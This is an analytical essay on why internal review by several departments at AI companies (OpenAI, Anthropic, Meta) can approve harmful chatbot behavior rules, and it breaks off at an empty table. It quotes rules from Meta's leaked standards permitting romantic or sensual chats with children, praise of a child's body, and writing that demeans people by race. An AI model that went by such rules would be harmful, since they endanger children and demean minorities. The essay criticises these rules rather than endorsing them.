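# Why internal review by several departments can approve harmful AI behavior rules

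## How rules for chatbot behavior are written and approved

A behavior rule is a written statement of what an AI model may, must or must not do. Companies that run chatbots collect these rules in long documents. At some companies, including OpenAI and Meta, staff from several departments approve the text. A department with its own expertise and duties, such as legal, public policy, engineering or ethics, is called a function. In multi-function review, several functions in one company approve the same document. A function's recorded approval is its sign-off.

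A review by several departments can still approve a harmful rule. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's approved rules had allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Knowing what a behavior rule does and what an approver looks at before signing helps explain how this can happen.

### What a rule does

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, learns its behavior from data rather than from line-by-line programming. Written rules therefore change nothing until companies use them in training, instructions and tests.

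In training, people or other AI models write sample answers and grade the model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that earns high grades. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, intended the first draft of its public rulebook, the Model Spec, mainly for this work. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents the document as guidelines for researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for training on human grades. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has a similar document, the constitution for its model Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, discussed its use in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for the company. He considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such a document than giving it to the model as instructions. Claude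 does part of this work itself, guided by the constitution, so Carlsmith concluded that the word "ethical" in the constitution means, in some sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean while producing the data.

A company can also give rules to the model directly in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message.

Finally, testers use the rulebook as their standard. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests based on the Model Spec. It measured 72% compliance for the older model GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These percentages measure how closely a model's answers match the Model Spec, not whether the rules themselves are good. If a rule were harmful, a model that followed it would score higher, and testers who worked only from the rulebook would have no reason to report a problem.

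### Principle, rule and worked example

Rulebooks mix statements at different levels of detail. A principle states an aim or a value. A rule, in the narrow sense, specifies what the model should do in a type of situation. A worked example is a sample prompt with answers marked acceptable or unacceptable.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec contains broad goals, hard rules that users and developers cannot override, defaults that they can override, and lists of considerations for gray areas. It also includes short examples, which usually show one compliant answer and one violation, often for a hard prompt near a boundary. OpenAI keeps these examples few and uses larger sets of tests to cover rarer situations.

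Examples can strongly affect how a chatbot applies its rules, as a hypothetical case shows. A public library runs a chatbot that recommends novels. Its principle is to help readers enjoy books, and its rule is not to reveal how a book ends unless the reader asks. A mother writes that her nine-year-old cannot bear stories in which animals die, and asks whether the dog in a certain novel survives. The dog dies in the last chapter. This is an edge case, a situation near the boundary of a rule where the general principle does not settle the answer. A warning would spare the child distress but might spoil the book, and it is debatable whether the mother has asked how the book ends.

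So the drafters add a worked example. They mark an answer as acceptable if it tells her the dog dies and suggests another novel, and as unacceptable if it declines to give away the plot. Graders then know how to judge answers to this question, and they will probably treat questions about illness or divorce the same way.

The drafters could have swapped the two labels without changing the principle or the rule, so anyone who read only those two sentences would have approved either version.

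OpenAI's 2024 draft rulebook pairs two examples about shoplifting. The model should refuse a user who wants tips for getting away with it, but help a shop owner who wants to know which methods to look out for. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief could misuse the second answer. The rule these examples illustrate, that the model should not facilitate illegal activity, does not specify where to draw the line between the two requests.

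Carlsmith recommends examples for this purpose. He argues that rule writers need not define every term, and can include an example with the verdict for any edge case they care about. He adds that the remaining edge cases often matter less, because the stakes tend to shrink as a case approaches the boundary. That seems right for the library's dog, but it is less convincing when a case is unclear because the model lacks a fact. A message may come from a user of thirteen or thirty, and if the user is thirteen, a bad answer does as much harm as in the clearest case.

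Anthropic puts more weight on principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Carlsmith conceded in his talk that in many cases the constitution does not tell a reader what Claude will do. Someone who approves such a text can therefore check its general outlook, but leaves many specific decisions to whoever prepares the more detailed guidelines and the training data.

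### A review, step by step

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its full approval procedure. The sequence below is a simplified composite that uses the library's chatbot in place of a commercial one. A large company would involve more people and repeat some steps several times.

A product or policy team starts drafting rules to solve a problem, such as complaints from parents that the chatbot is evasive about sad endings. The drafters have the complaints, transcripts of real conversations, and the versions they tried and discarded. At this stage, the people who will later approve the rules have at most an item on a meeting agenda.

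The team then circulates its draft to other departments. A lawyer, a policy specialist and an engineer comment in a shared document, where they see the proposed wording and one another's remarks. They do not see the transcripts or discarded versions unless the drafters attach them. They also cannot check how the new rule will change the model's behavior, because no model has been trained on it yet.

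At sign-off, each approver has the revised text, perhaps with a summary, and the product team's deadline for a response. Sometimes the approver also sees which colleagues have already agreed. The record of the approval may list only the approver's name and department and the date. It would not show whether the lawyer read all of the worked examples or only the passages about copyright.

The approved text then goes to the training staff. They turn it into grading instructions, write further examples for situations that the rulebook does not cover, and prepare the prompts with which AI models generate more data. Outside contractors who grade answers may get a shortened guide. This material shapes the model more directly than the rulebook does, but the approvers do not see it unless somebody sends it back to them. Describing Anthropic's practice, Carlsmith said that the training data has to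 be consistent with the constitution, but that choices made along the way can still influence the result. He was concerned that the public cannot inspect this stage. He did not discuss whether Anthropic's own reviewers inspect it.

Companies keep editing the rules for as long as the product exists. The person approving an edit typically looks at the changed passage, with the old wording beside the new, and doesn't reread the whole document, which she may have last read a year ago. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. Not all of these updates were small. The October update included a new section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, along with a batch of copy edits, and the December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

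OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec an authority level, which determines who may override it. The September update renamed the top level and raised it above another that had held equal rank. A change like that can make an old rule bind more or less strongly even though its wording stays the same, so an approver who compared only the wording of each rule would miss the difference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

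In its 2026 account, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more have given input, including staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications, global affairs and other functions. Updates respond to public feedback, problems that staff find during development, changes in safety policy, and new products.

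OpenAI says it involves so many people because nobody can hold the full set of behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. That is a good reason to have many reviewers, but it also means that no single approver can vouch for the whole document. The result therefore depends on how the reviewers divide the document among themselves, which OpenAI does not describe. The company reports that people can often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely, but it does not explain what happens when they can't.

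OpenAI describes much of the work on the public Spec as translating existing internal work on behavior, safety and policy into something simpler and better organized. The Spec does not record every internal policy distinction, so those who approve it are often approving a summary of more detailed policies. OpenAI's account does not identify who approved those policies.

Anthropic names more contributors. Askell and colleagues credit Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, with most of the text, and Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on the model's nature, while Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky gave feedback and helped steer the project. Several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. The acknowledgments also list more than thirty other employees and sixteen outside commenters,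 including the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the bishop Paul Tighe.

These lists identify people who wrote and advised, but not anyone who approved the document or could have stopped it. In the constitution, Anthropic refers to its "official processes" for decisions and to internal mechanisms meant to keep the company from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, but it does not explain how either works. Carlsmith gave more detail when a member of the Yale audience asked how decisions are made. He called the process "pretty informal," with an org chart, discussions, and final deciders, much as at any private company. He thought it might need to become more formal as the stakes rise.

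Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps part of its rules out of public view. Its more specific guidelines cover, for instance, how Claude should treat ambiguous cybersecurity requests or where it should draw the line on medical advice. Anthropic may publish some of these guidelines but uses others mainly in training, "without broad publication". They must not conflict with the constitution, and the company has committed to revising the constitution if a conflict appears. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* web page still described the constitution as written for the mainline, general-access models, with some specialized models falling partly outside it.

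An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, argues that Anthropic's presentation of the constitution understates where the power to shape the model's behavior lies. The objection has merit for both companies when it comes to approval. Neither company discloses which departments must agree before a change takes effect, whether any one of them can block it, or how the company settles disagreements. They also don't disclose what approvers are given to read or who approves the unpublished guidance.

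### Four ways a harmful rule takes effect

Suppose the library's rulebook includes an example in which a thirteen-year-old asks for books about losing weight fast, and the answer marked acceptable is a list of fasting guides with no warning. This example could have taken effect in four ways.

| Way | What happened | At the library |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | No approver noticed the harm. | The example is on page 140, and every approver stopped reading before that. |
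| Accepted | Approvers noticed it and judged it fine. | They agreed that a library should not question what its readers borrow. |
| Overruled | An approver objected and lost. | The children's librarian protested, and the director kept the example. |
| Bypassed | The rule never went through review. | A trainer added the example to the contractors' guide after the last sign-off. |

A harm is "unseen" if the reviewer did not notice it, even if they read the text that contains it. A lawyer who read the example and thought only about copyright has not seen the harm. One review can also involve more than one category, as when an engineer misses the problem and a policy specialist notices it but does not object.

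The remedy depends on how the harmful rule reached the model. If approvers didn't notice it, the company can shorten the documents, allow more time for the examples, and assign readers to look for harm. These changes don't help if approvers read the rule and found it unobjectionable. The company then needs people who judge by another standard, or a standard that it did not set for itself. If an approver objected and was overruled, the review lacked stop authority, the power to halt a rule or a release until someone resolves the objection. Even perfect approvers can't stop a rule that bypasses them, so the remedy in that case has to cover the path from the rulebook to the model. Training staff should work only from approved text, and any edits should go back to the people who approved it.

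A company that picks the wrong remedy may spend effort and change nothing. If an objection was overruled, for example, adding a fifth approver may not help, because that person can be overruled too. Investigators can seldom tell from the sign-off sheet which failure occurred. The signatures look the same whether reviewers never saw the rule, saw and accepted it, or overruled an objector who eventually signed. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the margin comments, the successive drafts, and the date each example was added.

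## Meta's chatbot standards: what was approved and what the record shows

Outsiders have only some passages from Meta's approved chatbot rules, two company statements, a few internal messages from early 2024, and the judgment in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. These records show what the rules allowed and that safety staff lost some arguments about the same products. The drafts and reviewers' comments are not public, and the available records don't show how the people who signed the rules came to approve the worst passages.

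### What the approved document allowed

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, published on August 14, 2025, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

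According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* counts the ethicist among the engineering staff, while The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* lists the ethicist's sign-off separately. If Engadget is right, the review may not have had a separate ethics function.

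Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of the August report, gives the wording of several rules. One allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual." Another allowed it to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness, and a sample answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Engadget reported a similar limit in a pair of sample answers to a high school student, where romance and physical affection were acceptable but talk of intercourse was not.

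The document banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. A chatbot could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but it could not dehumanize them, for instance by comparing them to animals.

A third group of rules allowed false content as long as the chatbot stated that it was untrue. The example was an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection. The answer on race that was listed as acceptable, as Engadget quoted it, included no such disclaimer. It cited average scores on intelligence tests and ended with an assertion that its claim was a fact.

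Much of the document was more cautious. It barred the assistant from encouraging users to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice. Its image rules drew many fine distinctions. For the prompt "kids fighting", the assistant could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another.

The standards included a caveat that they did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. Approvers therefore had to judge only whether an answer was tolerable, and someone who found it distasteful could still have signed in good conscience.

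Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She said there were no legal answers yet, but that letting a user post troubling content was morally, ethically and technically different from generating it. Experienced reviewers could miss this distinction. Meta has long had to decide which user posts may stay up, and a reviewer used to that work might approve a demeaning sentence because a user would be free to post it, without asking whether Meta's own software should write it. No public evidence shows whether anyone at Meta reasoned this way.

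### Meta's replies

In Meta's first reply to the reporters who had obtained the document, spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He said such conversations with children never should have been allowed. According to Stone, Meta had clear policies on how its AI characters may respond, which prohibited content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

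Global News reported that Meta removed the passages about flirting with children only after the reporters asked about them. Stone said the company had not revised other passages that the reporters had flagged. Meta declined to comment on the race and royal examples or to provide the updated document.

In its statement to Engadget, Meta also said that, separate from the policies, there were "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" that reflected teams grappling with hypothetical scenarios. By this account, the offending passages had never been policy.

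If so, the lawyers, policy staff and engineers would have approved only the policies, and no one would have formally approved the examples in the same document. But staff and contractors used the whole document to decide what the chatbots should learn, so an answer marked acceptable could shape a model's behavior whether or not the company called it policy. Meta has not explained whether the approvers received the examples, whether their approval covered the examples or, if it did not, who was supposed to check them.

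The claim also fits some passages better than others. The sample answers to the high school student are plainly examples, but the statement that a chatbot may engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation is a general permission.

"Erroneous" is also ambiguous. The passages set an age limit and pair an acceptable answer with a similar unacceptable one, so someone had thought about where to draw the line, and a slip of the pen is hard to believe. The word could instead mean that a team wrote down a possible ruling for discussion and nobody removed it before approval. Meta's remark about teams grappling with scenarios would fit that explanation, and the drafts could confirm or refute it.

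### The request for the drafts

The day after the story appeared, US Senator Hawley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He requested every draft, redline and final version of the standards, including appendices and regional variants, by September 19, 2025. He also asked for the guidelines for evaluators, the safety reviews that mentioned minors, and anything that staff had prepared for senior leaders on these risks.

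Hawley wrote that the subcommittee intended to learn who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. In his numbered requests, however, he asked who had decided to remove or revise passages, when and why, but not who had originally approved them. Investigators would have had to reconstruct the approval from the drafts and the review records.

As of early December 2026, neither an answer from Meta nor any of the drafts appears to be public. The subcommittee may hold documents it has not released.

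Another senator, Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, called it inexplicable that the passage on children had ever been in the standards. He also noted that Meta officially bars children under 13 from its platforms, yet the document repeatedly used children in its hypothetical examples. The drafters evidently expected some children as young as eight to use the chatbots anyway, or at least thought the case worth a ruling.

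Meanwhile, according to The Decoder, Meta announced that its chatbots would block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions, which are chatbots with invented personalities, until a new version was ready.

### The New Mexico filings

The internal messages came out through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta did not release its companions until early 2024. When the state later asked for chatbot records, Meta objected that they were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case, and that it could not produce them so close to trial. According to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), the state won that dispute at a hearing on November 7, 2025.

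Some of the resulting emails and messages became public on January 26, 2026, a week before the trial. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of another Reuters report, describes their contents.

In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to a product that would offer adults romantic AI characters under 18. He wrote that creating and marketing it was not "advisable or defensible". The company's global head of safety agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters, because they sexualized minors.

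In February, an employee not named in the filing said Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance. But according to the summary of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to present the approach in terms of choice and non-censorship, to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have racier conversations about topics such as sex.

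In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that users under 18 could use. One of them recalled having "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents switch off the AI features. The leaders of the generative AI group had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

The filings also contain an email from Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, who considered the company's approach to sexualized companions unwise. He feared that teenagers might come to use the companions mainly for sexual interaction, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

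Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents to give an inaccurate picture. Stone said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance.

The messages support Meta on the second of those limits. The two safety officials had objected to underage characters for adults, and according to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with them. The record does not show him overruling that objection, though the limit may not have held in practice. The Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualized underage characters on Meta's platforms in April 2025. Meta's reply does not address the parental controls or romance that stops short of explicit sex.

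These documents are also indirect evidence. None of those cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg. The account of Zuckerberg's decision about parental controls comes from an employee who repeated what the AI group's leaders had said.

According to Engadget's summary of earlier Wall Street Journal reporting, Zuckerberg scolded staff after a 2023 hacker conference for making the chatbots too cautious, and the company then loosened its limits and created an exception to its ban on explicit role play. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

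In their messages, the employees who described Zuckerberg's wishes in early 2024 wrote about blocking explicit conversations with younger teenagers and about romance chatbots for minors. The standards that became public in 2025 permitted romance with a child but ruled out descriptions of sexual acts. The drafters may have written down a product decision that someone above them had already made. This is an inference from the similarity, and no public document connects the messages to the standards.

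### The trial, the verdict and the order

The state's case focused mainly on social media. CBS News reported that the state relied on an undercover investigation in which agents opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received.

Damon McCoy of New York University testified as an expert witness about Meta's internal tests of its chatbots. According to NYU Tandon's summary of his testimony, *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, the chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. These were adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to provoke forbidden answers, so the figure does not measure how often violations occur in ordinary conversations. Meta replied that it did not launch the product. If that is correct, the episode counts in the company's favor, because a check found a serious problem and the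 product was not released.

But the tests have little bearing on the approval of the rules. Like OpenAI's tests against its Model Spec, they measured whether a model obeyed the company's policies, not whether the policies were good.

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, to reach the number of violations the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. No part of the verdict, as the court describes it, concerns chatbots specifically. Evidence about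 chatbots may have influenced some jurors, but it is impossible to tell from the total how much.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. On August 6, 2026, he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention, screening and treatment. None of the fund's categories is specific to chatbots.

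This judgment addresses chatbots directly, but only in a few paragraphs of its 68 pages. Biedscheid cited testimony from an expert on online child exploitation that adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions. He noted that Meta had spent considerable time showing that adolescents work around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use was foreseeable and even to be expected.

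He therefore ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It must also prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The first order covers romantic interactions that are not explicit, which the standards had allowed.

Douek's distinction may help explain why Biedscheid could go this far, though he did not give it as his reason. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The New Mexico Department of Justice has said that the state deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher and instead challenged the company's own conduct in designing its products. Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because of Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. He raised neither concern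 about the chatbots, whose answers Meta's own systems produce.

The practical effect is still uncertain. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted that the safeguards cover only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline to introduce them, and that the company said it would appeal. The safeguards last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because he found the proposed duties and standards too vague. Meta must instead report on its own compliance twice a year.

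The trial ended in a $375 million verdict and a 68-page judgment, but the judgment contains nothing about the "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" or the people who approved them. The trial therefore did almost nothing to explain why Meta's internal review approved the standards.

### Unseen, accepted, overruled or bypassed

Safety staff asked for parental controls and did not get them, and the meeting summary records a wish for fewer restrictions than someone had proposed. Those were product decisions in early 2024. The filings do not show who wrote the examples in the standards, whether any approver read them, or whether anyone objected to the text. It is also not public whether the child safety officials were among the approvers. The objections to the product are evidence that somebody in the company saw a related danger, but they do not show that the reviewers of the standards heard those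 objections and dismissed them.

Meta's statement that the examples were separate from policy suggests that they bypassed review. The examples would have taken effect without review if nobody had to approve them, even though they were in an approved document, or if a team added them after the last signature. However, the document records that it was approved, and there is no public sign that this approval excluded the examples.

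Approvers could plausibly have missed the passages, including the one about an eight-year-old, because the document ran to more than 200 pages with hundreds of examples. Meta called the passages wrong as soon as outsiders drew attention to them. That response is consistent with an oversight, but it is equally consistent with approvers having found the passages acceptable in private and the company being unable to defend them in public.

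The best evidence that Meta accepted some of the rules is the passages it did not remove. When Stone spoke to the reporters, he knew which passages they had flagged, and he said that some had not been revised. By then, someone at Meta had seen those rules and left them in place, at least for the time being. The reporters did not list the unrevised passages, but the rule on demeaning statements may well have been among them. That rule permits demeaning people but forbids dehumanizing them, and such careful wording also suggests that its drafters meant it. The wording does not show whether the approvers agreed with the drafters, or even read that far.

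Different parts of the document may have been approved for different reasons. Senior leaders may have decided early on, despite the doubts of safety staff, that chatbots could be romantic with minors. The approvers may then have treated that decision as settled and missed what it led to in the example about the eight-year-old. This sequence would fit all the public evidence, but so would several others, and they would not all need the same remedy.

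### Why failed reviews are the visible ones

The public knows about Meta's standards because someone leaked them, and about the messages because a state sued. A review that works is unlikely to lead to a leak or a lawsuit, because when a lawyer strikes out a harmful example before approval, no chatbot uses it and reporters have nothing to expose. Willison (2025), a software developer and writer, regretted that Meta kept the standards confidential. He found the decision understandable, but considered such documents among the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave.

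The known cases are a biased sample of all reviews. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 95 of every 100 harmful rules, and those at another stop 50. If leaks expose three harmful rules that each company approved, outsiders cannot tell which company's review works better. Meta's case shows that several departments can approve a harmful rule, but not how often this happens.

Court records will also tend to overstate how common overruled objections are compared with harms that reviewers never noticed. Lawsuits turn up emails, and reviewers who object and are overruled often leave emails behind, unlike those who skim page 140 and notice nothing.

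In this case, too, other people chose what the public sees. The reporters picked striking passages from more than 200 pages, the attorney general picked messages that helped the state, and Meta did not release the revised document. Meta says it held back one product after testing, which is the closest this record comes to showing a check that worked. Even that became widely known only because the state's expert cited the tests against the company.

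## What each department checks, and what falls between them

Meta's standards recorded approval by legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist. Each department usually judges only the questions that its training and job cover, even though a list like this looks like four verdicts on the whole document.

Lawyers ask whether the company could be liable, for instance if an answer defames someone or breaks a privacy law. Public policy staff, who deal with legislators and regulators, ask how governments will react. Engineers ask whether people and models can apply the rule consistently, since graders who disagree about an example produce contradictory training data. Ethics staff ask whether the rule fits the company's stated principles.

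This is a simplification, since many lawyers also think about who might get hurt, and duties differ between companies, perhaps most of all for ethics staff. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists two duties in its profile of Meta's chief ethicist: identifying the ethical considerations around the company's AI products, and building tools that help staff make responsible decisions. Neither is a duty to approve or refuse particular rules, though a short profile may leave a lot out.

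### Four answers and a missing question

Suppose the drafters at the library add another worked example to the rulebook for their novel-recommending chatbot. A twelve-year-old boy who writes to the chatbot most evenings says it is his only friend, and asks whether it will miss him while he is at summer camp. The drafters mark an answer as acceptable if the chatbot says it will miss him terribly and hopes he comes back soon. Testers found another answer cold, so the drafters mark it as unacceptable. In that answer, the chatbot explains that a program can't miss anyone and mentions the Thursday reading club.

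The lawyer finds no defamation, copyright problem or personal data. The policy specialist knows that the city council has complained about explicit novels, but finds nothing explicit in the answer and thinks a council member might like it. The engineer shows both answers to ten graders, who all label them as the drafters did. The ethicist checks the answers against the library's published principles, which are to welcome every reader, respect their choices and never shame them. The approved answer is welcoming and the rejected one might embarrass the boy, so the ethicist writes "no objection," as the other three reviewers do.

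All four reviewers have read the example and answered their own questions correctly, but none has asked whether software should tell a lonely twelve-year-old that it will miss him. Some may have had a passing doubt and left it to a colleague. The lawyer assumes that the ethicist has thought about the boy, and the ethicist assumes that the product team has talked to someone who works with children. The sign-off sheet then records four statements of "nothing in my area" as approval of the answer, and the harm goes unnoticed.

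The four questions may protect the boy indirectly where the law and public opinion already recognize the harm, because an answer that harms him may then lead to a lawsuit or an angry council meeting. Evelyn Douek said of Meta's rules that there were no legal answers yet. While the law is unsettled, a lawyer can truthfully report a low risk of liability without telling anyone much about the risk to users. Policy staff may likewise discount reactions to a rule they expect to stay confidential.

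Still, gaps between departments don't explain Meta's worst passages very well. Asking how senators might react would have been enough for a policy specialist to see the problem with the sample answer praising an eight-year-old's body. The gaps better explain less obvious harms like the boy's, which may break no law and look harmless in a headline.

### What people who do this work report

Most research on cooperation between departments at AI companies relies on interviews, and much of it concerns fairness, meaning efforts to keep AI systems from treating some groups worse than others. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023). Participants said that technical staff tended to judge fairness by a model's output, without considering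 how the model would "interact with real customers." Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but could not always turn them into tests.

The sample included no legal or public policy staff. All the participants had worked on fairness, so the accounts of indifferent colleagues come from the people who cared about it most.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers who use generative AI or build it into products. They conducted 25 interviews and surveyed 303 people in product roles. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, had done little about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One said of the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passes through before launch, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." In earlier studies, engineers and designers described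 product managers as the people who decide ethical questions. The product managers, in turn, pointed to their own superiors, and Smith and colleagues ask where that chain ends.

In their survey, though, about 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team, while only 17% cited unclear expectations or unclear relevance to their role. Most of them may have accepted that the issue concerned them without knowing what it required. A lack of incentives was a challenge for 37%, and one interviewee explained that promotions depend on shipping products. The respondents described their own conduct, and many worked in fields such as manufacturing and retail, so the percentages are weak evidence about the companies that write behavior rules.

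*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so there is far more evidence about what practitioners say than about what improves decisions. Across the studies, engineers had trouble explaining test results to compliance staff, and people trained in law, ethics or design had trouble turning policies into guidance that engineers could use. Recent studies also describe companies setting up oversight boards with members from several departments.

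The review also shows that users seldom have a say. Companies consult them more than they used to, but mostly through intermediaries such as user researchers and after settling a product's core features. Reviewers can't assume that users share their priorities, either. In one survey that Deng, Balayn and colleagues discuss, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned toward safety and privacy.

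### Blame and effort

If the library's answer harms the boy, it is hard to say who is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual solutions, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to judge each person individually.

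Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A common excuse in organizations is that someone else would have done the same. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else involved, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the outcome would not have happened without it.

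If all four departments must sign, each signature was necessary, and no reviewer can use the excuse that theirs made no difference. If the company can go ahead over an objection, each reviewer can use that excuse, and the only reply is Thompson's broader test.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because "the chatbot harmed children" points to no one, while "nobody had the job of considering the child in the example" points to whoever set up the review. He doesn't accept negligent ignorance as an excuse. To be responsible, an official need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. The library's lawyer may have had no reason to think about the boy's friendships, but the director who divided up the work could have noticed that nobody else would.

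The problem of many hands is a moral problem about blame, while diffusion of responsibility is the causal claim that people do less when they share responsibility with others. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this effect in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies. In a related effect called social loafing, people put in less effort in a group than they would alone. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, researchers have seen social loafing in situations such as a tug-of-war, where the members share responsibility for a failure and nobody can single out the culprit.

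Four reviewers may all work hard and still produce a harm that is hard to blame on any of them, and a reviewer may skim a document even though everyone knows it was hers to check. Incentives link blame to effort. Thompson argues that penalties encourage responsible behavior less effectively when they don't fall on acts for which people could reasonably believe they are responsible. But showing that blame is hard to assign does not show that anyone worked less. The product manager trusted colleagues to have approved a tool, but nobody measured what that person checked. Experiments in which several people look for the same errors test more directly whether people check less carefully when others are checking too.

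The library's mistake requires neither explanation. All four reviewers did their jobs properly, and spending twice as long on the same questions would not have changed their answers.

### Facts that only one person knows

The reviewers may also have known more than they wrote. Suppose the engineer knows that the model will extend the example to any reader who sounds lonely. The policy specialist has heard from local schools that a third of the evening users are under thirteen. The lawyer knows that, for privacy reasons, no one at the library reads children's conversations. None of these facts is alarming alone, and none affects the answer that the reviewer who knew it had to give. Together, they mean the chatbot will tell many lonely children that it misses them, and no adult at the library is likely to notice if one of them grows too attached.

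Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group has enough information to find the best option, but each member's share of it favors a worse one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) created one with 228 university students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive traits, four neutral and four negative. The other two each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

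In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In the others, each member read only two of A's positive traits but all four negative ones, along with a selection of traits that made one of the rivals look good. Together, the four members still had the complete profiles. All participants knew that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

| Information | Groups that decided | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
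|---|---|---|---|
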